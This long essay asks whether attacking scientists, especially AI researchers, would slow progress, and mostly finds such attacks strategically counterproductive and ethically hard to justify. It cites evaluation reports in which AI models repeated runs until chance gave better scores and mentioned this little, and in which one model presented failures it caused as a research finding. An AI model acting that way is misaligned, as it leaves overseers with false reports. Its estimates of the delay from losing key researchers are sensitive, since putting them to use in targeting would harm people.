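*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It uses a regression to divide each model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning into four parts: the computing power used to train the model, its release period, the company that made it, and an unexplained remainder. The release period captures methods the whole field shares, and the company captures private techniques and data.

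Multiplying the computing power used to train a model by ten raised its odds of a correct answer 2.2-fold, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 percent. For the highest-scoring models, computing power explained 80 to 90 percent of performance. The computing power used to train them grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, while improvements in shared methods raised performance as much as a 7.5-fold increase in computing power would have. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in computing power was about four times as large as the gain from shared methods.

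Across all models, differences between companies explained 14 to 18 percent of the variation in scores. That is a rough upper limit on what a company's private methods, which are the work of whole teams, contributed on average. But Mertens and colleagues found large differences within companies. After allowing for company and release period, a model near the top of the range used computing power 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. Part of this difference may be due to good judgement by the people in charge of a model, luck, or a decision to tune the model for that kind of test.

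The growth of computing power gives us a way to turn ideas into time. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If a method makes training *g* times as efficient, then without it the same progress would take another

ln *g* / ln 4.1

years of growth in computing power.

| Gain in efficiency | Time for computing power to make up for it |
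|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| 2-fold | 6 months |
| 10-fold | 1.6 years |
| 77-fold (the Transformer at the scale of 2017) | 3.1 years |

These figures usually exaggerate the delay because they are calculated as if nobody else would ever have found the method. For example, Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in computing power, or 1.6 years of growth. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released the following January, only 130 days behind it.

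The figures could also be too low. Investors might have spent less on computing if better methods hadn't made the results so impressive. An idea also saves more time when computing power grows slowly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a method that doubled efficiency would save nine months instead of six. Mertens and colleagues expect the best models to depend more on better methods if growth in computing slows.

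Data is the hardest of the three to assess, because Mertens's team counts a company's datasets among its private techniques and Gundlach's team ran no experiments on data. Most older web-text datasets are within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, but one newer dataset's creators claim a tenfold gain. Choosing and cleaning data takes skill, so progress from data may still depend on people, though probably on large teams.

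### Can computing power replace researchers?

Laboratories also use computing power to test ideas. If more of it can make up for having fewer researchers, losing staff matters less.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily computing power can replace researchers, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. A laboratory can fairly easily replace researchers with computing power when σ is above 1, but needs the two in almost fixed proportions when σ is near 0. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 and looked at how computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

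Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that the two are good substitutes. The second counted the experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, since experiments need more computing as models grow. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data can't show which model is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research used a third as much computing as training at every company in every year.

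For the loss of a single person, the choice of model makes little difference. If a laboratory divides its research budget efficiently, both models imply that a small loss of staff reduces its research effort by roughly

(pay as a share of research spending) × (share of research labour lost)

Suppose researchers' pay is half of research spending. Losing one of 1,000 equally productive researchers then reduces research effort by 0.05 percent, and losing someone who does the work of 20 reduces it by 1 percent. The models differ much more for large losses. If the laboratory lost half its researchers but kept the same computing power, effort would fall by about 27 percent in the first model and by half in the second.

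Both models assume researchers are interchangeable, so they can't show whether any one researcher does the work of 20. They also count only effort, though someone who steered a whole laboratory away from a mistaken approach would contribute more than they could by working extra hours.

### What automation changes

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up is due to AI. METR would not be surprised by a rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

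Choosing good ideas and interpreting results have been harder to automate. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a new training technique and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published too recently to be in the models' training data. The better model achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gains. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and barely mentioned this in their write-ups.

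Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to settle for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.

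As long as people supply the judgement, automation could make a project more dependent on them. Suppose a project needs two weeks of deciding what to try and eight weeks of coding, and AI cuts the coding to one week. Losing the person who decides might double the time spent deciding, which would add 20 percent to the original ten-week project but 67 percent to the new three-week one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same kind of bottleneck, in which a shortage of people for the parts of research that AI agents can't help with can hold back the whole.

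Automation could also make people easier to replace. A newcomer with capable AI agents may need fewer colleagues and less time to take over somebody's work. If AI acquires good research judgement too, any company with the models and enough computing power will have a substitute for its best researchers. Lifland and colleagues forecast that in 2027 AI will probably reach the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The November results suggest that AI still has some way to go, but Owen and Bye think that recent models did far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

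### What a six-week delay costs

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

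The estimate is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. A rule that slows every new model has a much larger effect. Anthropic also says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on better models. Lifland estimates that doing this for every model would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. They think the effect is no larger because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

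If pausing a major part of a leading company's work for 42 days delays AI progress by two or three days, losing one typical employee probably delays it less. Colleagues continue working, as Anthropic's researchers are doing, and so do rival companies.

The estimate is much less informative about the loss of an exceptional researcher. The AI Futures Project modelled a temporary pause in training in which Anthropic keeps all its staff and their tacit knowledge. A lost researcher may never return, and if others relied on that person's ideas, their work could all slow down. In that respect the loss is more like the waiting period, whose effect builds up over time.

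We can use the steady-progress model to estimate roughly how large such a loss would have to be to cause a long delay. Suppose a milestone is two years away, and the field loses someone who supplies 1 percent of its progress and whom nobody replaces. The milestone then arrives about a week late. For it to arrive a year late, that person would have to supply a third of the field's progress.

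## Strategic objections to attacks on individuals

Even when losing a scientist would slow the work, attacking one can leave the attacker worse off. The attack may harm people who mattered little to the work, or provoke a reaction that speeds it up or rules out better ways of slowing it. Both states and private attackers have run into these problems.

### How attacks fail or backfire

Tobey thinks an attacker would need detailed knowledge of a programme's daily problems to find the right people, and a secret programme tries to hide those problems. Rank is a poor guide because, depending on the stage of the work, engineers may matter more than scientists, and the technicians who run the machines may matter most. Tobey puts the number of key people in a nuclear weapons programme in the hundreds, and finds it hard to imagine a country with enough scientists to run one but too few to survive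 the loss of several. This argument is convincing for a whole programme, but less so for a small group within it that has skills nobody else has.

An attacker cannot choose the victim's successor, who may be less able but may also be more determined, or readier to drop an approach that wasn't working. Newcomers revived some biomedical subfields after a leading scientist died, but those scientists had not been murdered. Tobey accepts that an attack might deter other scientists from joining a programme or staying in it, which could make the delay longer than the loss of the victims' own work would.

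Killing scientists can attract recruits as well as deter them. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an Iranian official said after the June 2025 attacks that "Hundreds of nuclear scientists can replace those who were martyred". A government that honours dead scientists as martyrs gives their students a patriotic reason to carry on the work. The official's claim isn't evidence that anyone did so, and outsiders can't tell whether fear or anger affected recruitment in Iran more.

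Tobey also expects attacks to make a programme more secretive, since a leak can now cost lives. Foreign governments need information about a programme to block its imports, negotiate limits on it or bomb it, so an attack that increases secrecy makes these other options harder. Secrecy also slows the scientists, but the programme's enemies may still worry more than before if they can't see its progress, because they have to plan for the worst.

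Tobey compares inspectors' work to making a mosaic, and thinks that without access to individual scientists they would lack half the tiles. A government may refuse interviews because it fears for its staff, or it may use that fear as an excuse, and other countries will struggle to tell which.

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, and Abbas Milani, a historian of Iran, extend this argument to diplomacy in an article that Stanford FSI's *Hecker & Milani* summarises. They think killing nuclear scientists makes it harder to reduce the threat of nuclear war, because the world needs such experts to work together on nuclear risks. Hecker himself visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992, and American and Russian scientists then spent years working together to improve the security of Russian nuclear material.

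That cooperation needed the consent of both governments, and Iran's government might have refused even without the killings. Hecker and Milani, two prominent critics of the killings, see other serious obstacles to a settlement. In *Time for Iran to make a no-enrichment nuclear deal* (2025), they blame Iran's leaders for refusing to give up uranium enrichment and for rhetoric that got in the way of sober discussion.

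A country whose scientists are attacked may retaliate against the attacker's scientists. In October 2024, Israeli authorities said they had arrested seven people recruited by Iran who were planning to kill an Israeli nuclear scientist. On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began killing scientists in the 12-day war, an Iranian missile hit the Weizmann Institute of Science, south of Tel Aviv, and wrecked dozens of laboratories. Iran had many other reasons to attack Israel by then, so we can't attribute the strike to the killings alone.

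An opinion article in Physics World warns that if states come to accept killing scientists as a precaution, little will stop their rivals from doing the same. Countries with many prominent scientists who live and travel openly have the most to lose from such a change. Attacks may also harm the attacker's allies. Krzyzaniak (2020), in *Four Ways the Killing of Iran's Nuclear Scientist*, argued that Mohsen Fakhrizadeh's death would undercut US national security, though US officials may or may not have known of the plan in advance.

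### When a short delay might be worth the cost

Defenders of such attacks can accept most of this and still say that a state in mortal danger needs whatever time it can get. Tobey explains, without endorsing the reasoning, that doubts about intelligence or side effects can seem irrelevant to a government that thinks the harm from doing nothing would be infinite. He expects prudent states to consider killing only if they have solid evidence of a secret weapons programme, the programme belongs to a hostile power that threatens their existence and can't be deterred, and diplomacy has no credible chance of success.

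The reasoning overlooks the possibility that an attack makes the bomb more likely. Suppose a rival's leaders will order a bomb with probability *p*, and would then have it for *T* of the years that the threatened state is worried about. An attack delays the bomb by *d* years but raises the probability of the order to *p′*. The expected number of years under threat falls only if

*p′*(*T* − *d*) < *pT*

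If *T* is ten years, *d* is one year and *p* is 50 percent, the attack makes matters worse once it raises the probability above about 56 percent. The harm done by each year under threat multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. However terrible the bomb would be, the attack makes matters worse if it does more to provoke the rival than to delay it.

A short delay is most useful when the danger will soon end for some other reason. If Germany had been close to building a bomb in late 1944, delaying it by a year could have removed the threat, because the Allies expected to defeat Germany before long. Israel's conflict with Iran shows no sign of ending soon, so a short delay to an Iranian bomb is less useful.

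A state might also try to accumulate short delays by attacking repeatedly. Each attack gives the programme another reason to hide its staff and train deputies, so later attacks may well achieve less. According to the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent*, Whitlark has identified 48 killings of scientists who worked on nuclear weapons projects, and remarked that this "isn't many" if the strategy works. The number may be low only because few states have faced a threat they thought serious enough.

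Tobey sees one advantage of covert killing over bombing: a state can deny it and so may provoke less retaliation. Israel gave up this advantage in 2025 by claiming responsibility. But a country that is already bombing another has less diplomacy and cooperation left to lose, so killing scientists probably does less additional harm to its strategic interests in wartime than in peacetime.

### What happens when leaders are killed

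Political scientists and economists have studied the killing of political and military leaders much more closely than the killing of scientists. In *When Heads Roll* (2009), Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a terrorist group's leader died or was captured. Groups that lost leaders were no more likely to collapse than other groups, and older, larger and religious groups were especially resilient. She later argued that this resilience comes from popular support and from bureaucracy, because a group with fixed roles and rules can fill a vacancy without much disruption.

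Bryan Price reached a more favourable conclusion in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), which covers 207 groups active between 1970 and 2008. A group that lost its leader in its first year was more than eight times as likely to end as one that had not. The effect halved over a group's first ten years and may have disappeared after about twenty. Price's findings differ from Jordan's partly because she counted the loss of a leader as decisive only if the group soon stopped operating, while he looked at how long groups lasted.

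Governments probably try hardest to kill the leaders of the most dangerous groups, so comparing those groups with others is misleading. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) largely avoids this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders, 118 in all. If luck decides which attempts succeed, the failures can serve as controls. Governments were more likely to defeat an insurgency after a successful attempt than after a failed one, and the war was more likely to end quickly. But Carson's *Assessing the Effectiveness of High-Profile Targeted Killings in the "War on Terror"* (2017) found that killing senior figures in the global jihadist movement had mostly negligible effects.

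In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders. Of the 251 serious attempts they found between 1875 and 2004, 59 killed the leader. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after the killing of an autocrat than after a failed attempt on one. Killing a democratic leader made no comparable difference to the country's institutions.

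These results are a poor guide to the effects of attacking researchers. The outcomes studied are the end of a group, a war or a regime, which have no equivalent in a field of research. Unlike a new dictator, who can reverse a policy by decree, a physicist's successor usually inherits the same problem and the same instructions.

Price thinks the leaders of terrorist groups are often hard to replace because the groups are violent, secretive and held together by shared values. Companies and universities have deputies, payrolls and job advertisements, so in this respect they are closer to the bureaucratic groups that coped best with losing a leader. A government may also win its war by breaking up a single insurgent group, whereas a laboratory's competitors keep working after it collapses. The comparison with terrorist groups is closest for a small, secret project built around its founder, such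 as Gerald Bull's gun, but even then it applies only to that project and not to a whole field.

### Private attacks on scientists and technologists

Private attackers face the same problems as states, and they also lack intelligence services to help choose a target and diplomats to make use of a delay. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, carried out 16 attacks in the United States between 1978 and 1995, hoping to bring down industrial society. He killed three people and injured 23. His victims included a geneticist, a computer scientist, an airline president and the owner of a computer shop. The last person he killed was the head of a Californian forestry association, but he had meant to kill the man's predecessor.

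Computing and genetics advanced rapidly during Ted Kaczynski's bombing campaign, and there is no sign that he slowed either. In 1995, newspapers printed his essay after he threatened further attacks. His brother recognised the ideas and alerted the FBI. Kaczynski pleaded guilty in 1998 and died in prison in 2023. He did gain readers, and GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) calls him the ideological forefather of modern anti-technology extremism. It also cites research that found an association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, though this does not show that one causes the other.

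Environmental extremists have more often attacked commercial and industrial sites tied to a particular grievance, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *From Earth Liberation to Accelerationism*. Some animal rights extremists went after researchers at home. In 2006, attackers looking for a primate researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, went to an elderly neighbour's house by mistake. That summer a colleague who feared for his family gave up primate research, so intimidation can end one person's work. It can also rally support for the research. After attackers burned another UCLA neuroscientist's car in 2009, he organised a demonstration in favour of animal research that drew several hundred people.

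In Britain, a campaign against the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences combined lawful protest with threats and violence. Its managing director was among those injured, and its bank and insurers dropped it. The government then arranged banking and insurance for the company, which survived. The campaign did not stop animal research in Britain, where the number of procedures on animals rose from about 2.6 million in 2001 to 3.8 million in 2011, mainly because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice.

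New laws followed in both countries. In 2005, Parliament made it a crime to use threats or other unlawful acts to disrupt the contracts of animal research organisations, and in 2009 a court jailed seven of the campaigners for up to 11 years. The US Congress passed the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act in 2006, which extended an earlier law to cover threats against people connected with animal research and their relatives. Civil liberties groups objected that it could also deter peaceful protest. In 2008, California passed its own law to protect researchers.

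Early on 10 April 2026, somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texas man who had allegedly gone on to threaten people at OpenAI's headquarters. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he had written about AI as a threat to human survival. California prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes. The state charges carry penalties of 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

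He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May. According to Newsday, his lawyer said that he had been in a mental health crisis and that prosecutors had charged him excessively. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 8 July, the judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August. The defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment.

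Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful systems, said the accused had no role in the group. He had posted 34 messages on its online forum over about two years, but none explicitly called for violence.

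In the same week, on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing such centres, according to the Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. The next day, attackers struck a research centre under construction in Pisa and electrical facilities in central France. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research institute in The Hague, reports that anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and war. Two men allegedly fired shots at Altman's home days after the fire there.

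The attackers do not seem to share one cause. Some objected to a local building project, others to the arms industry, and the man accused of the attack on Altman's home feared human extinction. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* notes that research on AI and terrorism contains very little about people like these. By October, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was comparing the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes had emerged.

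Companies have responded by spending more on protection. AlterNet, summarising *The Guardian*, says that SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in 2025, twice as much as two years earlier, and that leading AI companies are hiring counter-terrorism experts. Musk is controversial for many reasons, so his security spending is at best a rough measure of this response. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company is building a system to monitor anti-AI activism.

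Better protection for executives may shift the danger to people who do not develop AI. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, told the Miami Herald that when executives get bodyguards, "the violence doesn't disappear, it displaces toward softer, more accessible targets". He was referring to local officials, who have public addresses and no guards. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, has found that some of the most threatening language concerns local decisions about data centres.

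### What violence does to its own cause

An attacker who wants to slow a technology usually needs other people's support, because a single attack can't stop a field but a law might. The best evidence on whether violence wins support comes from protest movements.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) examined Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests gave the Democrats 1.6 to 2.5 percent more of the presidential vote. Because rain keeps people off the streets, Wasow used rainfall in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, as a natural experiment to estimate the effect of violent protest. He concluded that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters towards the Republicans that year, probably enough to decide the election.

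Some researchers doubt the method. Jonathan Mellon has pointed out that weather affects so many things that rain could be linked to votes for reasons other than protest. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found the opposite effect in a 2019 study of the Los Angeles area, where voters became more willing to support spending on public schools after the 1992 riot.

*Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, describes an experiment in which 800 Americans read about clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, readers found them less reasonable and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. The experimental design can rule out the weather as an explanation, but the study measured immediate reactions to a written account, which may fade or may not affect how anyone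 votes.

Defenders of militancy often cite a later finding by the same three researchers. In experiments published in 2022, radical tactics by one faction of a movement increased support for a more moderate faction, which looked reasonable by comparison. This "radical flank" effect depends on people telling the two factions apart, and greater support for the moderate faction does not necessarily get its policies adopted.

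Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that, of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede, 53 percent of the nonviolent ones achieved their goals, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. They think nonviolent campaigns do better mainly because many more people are willing to join them. Critics reply that people may take up arms where peaceful protest has no hope, which would lower the success rate of violent campaigns whether or not violence itself helps. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley add that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots, and that such unarmed violence has often accompanied moves towards democracy.

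Nearly all of this research is about crowds, and an attack on a scientist's home has more in common with terrorism. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms found that 28 terrorist groups achieved 7 percent of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mainly attacked civilians did worst, because the public took the attacks as proof that the groups wanted to destroy its society, regardless of their stated demands. Jakana Thomas found in 2014 that African rebel groups that used more terrorism were more likely to win negotiations and concessions. But those groups were fighting civil wars and could offer to end them, which a lone attacker can't do.

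No study appears to have measured how attacks on AI executives or researchers affect support for slowing AI, so what follows is inference. The closest parallels suggest such attacks would do harm. Opponents can use them to discredit peaceful critics, and some already have. National Review's *The Rising Tide of Anti-AI Violence* treats the April attacks as a revival of violent Luddism, and approvingly cites a *Washington Post* editorial that linked the Indianapolis shooting to wider hostility to data centres. Police may also start to treat criticism as a warning sign. According to Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees "AI Criticism" as Domestic Terrorism*, a nonprofit news organisation appeared in law enforcement intelligence reports just for covering the local effects of a data centre in Georgia.

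Even a small loss of political support could outweigh the delay from an attack, which was about a week in the earlier example of someone who supplies 1 percent of AI progress. Suppose a law or an international agreement would delay progress by a year. An attack that lowered the chance of its adoption by two percentage points would lose about as much expected delay as it gained, since 2 percent of 52 weeks is about one week.

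A slowdown would also need help from the people who build AI, especially in verifying it. Some AI company employees still supported the idea after the April attack, and in July they published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Nobody knows whether the attack deterred anyone from signing, but people who fear for their families have less reason to trust a movement that the public associates with violence.

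## Ethical objections to harming scientists

An attack that slowed a dangerous technology without any strategic drawback could still be wrong, because usefulness alone doesn't justify killing someone. Philosophers disagree about what could justify it, and some think that a few weapons scientists might lose their moral protection from attack.

### Killing as a way of using people

A person who tries to murder somebody may lose the right not to be killed, but nobody loses it just because others would benefit from their death. Seth Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, explains this by comparing people with machines. A factory owner can break up one machine to repair another without wronging anybody, but a surgeon who took an unwilling person's organs to save several patients would be treating that person as a supply of spare parts. Lazar thinks our rights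 to life and liberty protect us against such treatment, even when it would do more good than harm.

In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished between harming someone to remove an obstacle and harming someone because the harm itself is useful. Killing a scientist purely to end that scientist's work removes an obstacle, while killing a scientist to frighten colleagues into resigning makes use of the death, since the plan would fail if the colleagues never heard about it. Most fields can replace most people, so an attacker who hopes for a long delay usually has to rely on fear, and killing for that purpose is more open to objection.

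### Who loses protection in war

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that soldiers on both sides lose their right not to be attacked because they have allowed themselves to become dangerous, while everyone else keeps that right. An army may attack a military target knowing that some civilians will die, provided the number is not excessive, but it may not aim at them.

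Walzer made a partial exception for munitions workers. He distinguished people who make what soldiers need to fight, such as shells, from people who make what soldiers need to live, such as food. An army may attack munitions workers in their factory if it has no other way to stop production, but not in their homes. A scientist who designs warheads has more in common with a munitions worker than with a farmer. By Walzer's reasoning, an army might be justified in attacking a weapons laboratory during a war, but not in killing its scientists at home or on their way to work, which is where attackers killed several Iranians.

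Jeff McMahan, Walzer's most influential critic, bases liability to harm on responsibility. In his view, people are liable to harm if they have lost their right against it by being responsible for an unjust threat. Being dangerous is not enough. The Allied soldiers who landed in Normandy were dangerous to the Germans defending the beaches, but they were fighting for a just cause and had done nothing to lose their rights. People can also be liable without carrying a weapon. A leader who orders an unjust attack is liable even though somebody else fires the missile.

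The two views can give opposite answers about the same person. In Walzer's view, a bomb designer at Los Alamos in 1944 would have had the same status as one in Germany, but in McMahan's, their status would have depended on which side had a just cause, and each side believed that it did.

McMahan's view may also make far too many people liable to attack. Lazar notes that up to a quarter of a modern industrial country's population may work in war-related industries, and others pay taxes or vote for the government. If a little responsibility is enough to make someone liable, many of these people become legitimate targets when their country fights an unjust war. Terrorists already use this argument to defend attacks on citizens of democracies.

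Carolina Sartorio, writing for the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere (2020), attributes to McMahan and Cécile Fabre the view that most civilians contribute too little to be liable. Sartorio objects that causation doesn't come in degrees, so one person can't be more of a cause than another. Another problem, described in Justice Everywhere's *Causal Contribution in War*, is that the size of a contribution can depend on circumstances outside a person's control, including whether someone else would have done the job. For example, driving munitions to the front may make much more difference in some battles than in others.

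Helen Frowe points out that the number of liable people depends largely on how much responsibility liability requires. She argued in *Defensive Killing* (2014) that killing civilians is not generally worse than killing soldiers. An opinion article in Daily Maverick (2026) says that almost all contemporary just war theorists still want strong protection for civilians who are innocent in relation to the conflict. The dispute over weapons designers is about whether they are innocent in that sense. They contribute much more than taxpayers do, but they are further from the harm than soldiers are.

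### Meisels on nuclear scientists

In *Assassination* (2014), Tamar Meisels applies these theories to the deaths of five Iranian scientists since 2007. She starts from the position that scientists are civilians, whom the law protects against murder and treacherous killing in peacetime and against deliberate attack in war. She also accepts that there are powerful moral arguments against assassination in particular.

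Meisels bases her case for an exception on Walzer's treatment of munitions workers and McMahan's idea of responsibility. Under theories of just war, some civilians partly share a soldier's status if they pose an unjust threat or are responsible for one. Neither these theories nor international law fully protects weapons factories and their staff. Meisels concludes that scientists who help make weapons "may in some cases be morally liable to direct harm".

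Meisels therefore allows for two kinds of harm. The law already permits an attack on a weapons plant that may kill scientists inside, as long as the expected deaths are proportionate to the military gain. She also allows that deliberately targeting a scientist may sometimes be morally permissible. This exception covers only people involved in making weapons, not physicists in general, and only if they threaten others unjustly or share responsibility for such a threat. She does not claim that the law permits targeting them, or that every scientist on a weapons project is liable to attack.

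The two halves of her case are hard to reconcile. Walzer's exception covers munitions workers only in wartime and inside the factory, whatever their side is fighting for. McMahan's principle applies anywhere, but only to people responsible for an unjust threat. Any justification for killing a scientist at home in peacetime must therefore rely on the scientist's responsibility alone, and the comparison with munitions workers adds little support.

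Even if a scientist were liable to be killed, that would not be enough to justify killing them. If the police can safely arrest a murderous gunman, they should not shoot him, even if he has lost his right not to be shot. An attack on a liable scientist could likewise be wrong because it was unnecessary or because it would kill bystanders.

Another question is who decides that a particular scientist is responsible. Gross (2006), in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*, argues that treating people as wrongdoers and killing them by name without due process is "extra-judicial execution and murder". He suggests a court review or a trial in the person's absence, though he cites Meisels's objection that neither is easy to carry out consistently. Meisels has elsewhere defended the targeted killing of terrorists, arguing that they are combatants. Olimpia Loddo, in Pavlović, Burelli and colleagues'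 *Comments on Tamar Meisels’ “Targeted Killing with Drones?”*, replies that terrorists acting within a country are criminals, and that even the worst criminal has a right to a trial. A scientist who has never fought anyone has at least as strong a claim to a trial.

Some defenders of the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh deny that he was a civilian. Tikvah's *The Moral and Legal Case for Killing an Iranian Nuclear Scientist* (2020) endorses Richard Kemp's argument for the killing and stresses that Fakhrizadeh was a brigadier general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard. That argument does not apply to university professors without military rank or to employees of private companies.

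### From the laboratory to the harm

Even a scientist who does weapons research is usually several decisions away from any victim. Others must order the weapon, finish it and choose to use it. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a government will order a bomb, a 50 percent chance that it will then succeed in building one, and a 4 percent chance that it will use it. The scientist's work then has a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack. A bomb can also do harm without exploding, because its owner can use it to threaten neighbours or shield its own aggression. The scientist is then responsible for helping a government to intimidate others, which is less serious than helping it to destroy a city.

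Outsiders also rarely know what a scientist intends. Garren (2016), in *Science Under the Gun*, argues that when attackers killed the Iranian scientists, nobody knew whether they were building a bomb or whether Iran's leaders would use one. Building centrifuges does not prove either. Even if a government that hides its work should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty, the scientist may have had no say in hiding it. Some scientists may also not be free to resign, which reduces their responsibility. Attackers can also guess wrong. In Zurich in 1944, Moe Berg had orders that might have led him to kill Heisenberg over a bomb Germany wasn't building.

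Much dangerous research also has civilian uses. Garren imagines a biologist who studies a deadly disease for peaceful reasons, but whose work others could quickly turn into a weapon. He thinks a government may watch the biologist and take other non-violent precautions, but may not kill them for what others might do. Qaiumzadeh (2025), in *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science*, says the Iranians killed in June 2025 worked on subjects such as materials science and lasers. Some may also have worked on weapons, as Israel claimed, but nobody could tell that from their fields alone.

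Garren accepts that scientists would lose their immunity if their country was at war, they were actively building a bomb for use against the enemy, and its use was likely, at least while they were doing that work. He thinks Robert Oppenheimer and some of his colleagues met this standard. By contrast, he argues that the United States and Israel had no just cause for war with Iran when the killings took place, and that the danger was years away.

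A common defence of killing scientists is that it can prevent a war. The Algemeiner's *Is Killing Iran's Nuclear Scientists a War Crime?* (2020) argues that as the time Iran needed for a bomb shrank, other countries would come to see a military strike as their only option, and that killing scientists lengthened that time. The article quotes the *Jerusalem Post* journalist Yonah Jeremy Bob, who thought Israel had probably killed Fakhrizadeh to avoid a war.

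Garren answers that a lesser harm can't be justified as an alternative to a greater one that would also be wrong. A kidnapper can't defend himself by saying he could have committed murder. If a state has no right to go to war, it can't justify killing a scientist as the milder option. This defence is stronger if war would have been justified, but the attacker must then show that the killing would replace the war. Israel went to war with Iran less than five years after Fakhrizadeh's death, and nobody can show that the war would otherwise have come sooner.

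Families have the strongest claim to protection, because they have usually contributed nothing to the work. Attacks in June 2025 killed one scientist's 17-year-old son and another's wife. Anyone who strikes a home at night must expect a family to be there, even if the attacker does not intend to kill them. Garren asks why someone who kills scientists to sow fear should stop at scientists, if killing their spouses and children would work better. Anyone who answers that the children have done nothing wrong has accepted that a killing's usefulness is not enough to justify it, and must then show what the scientist did wrong.

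### When enough lives are at risk

Suppose a biologist is an hour away from releasing a germ that will kill millions, believes it is harmless, and can't be warned. A guard can stop the release only by killing the biologist. Many people who take rights very seriously would think the guard may shoot.

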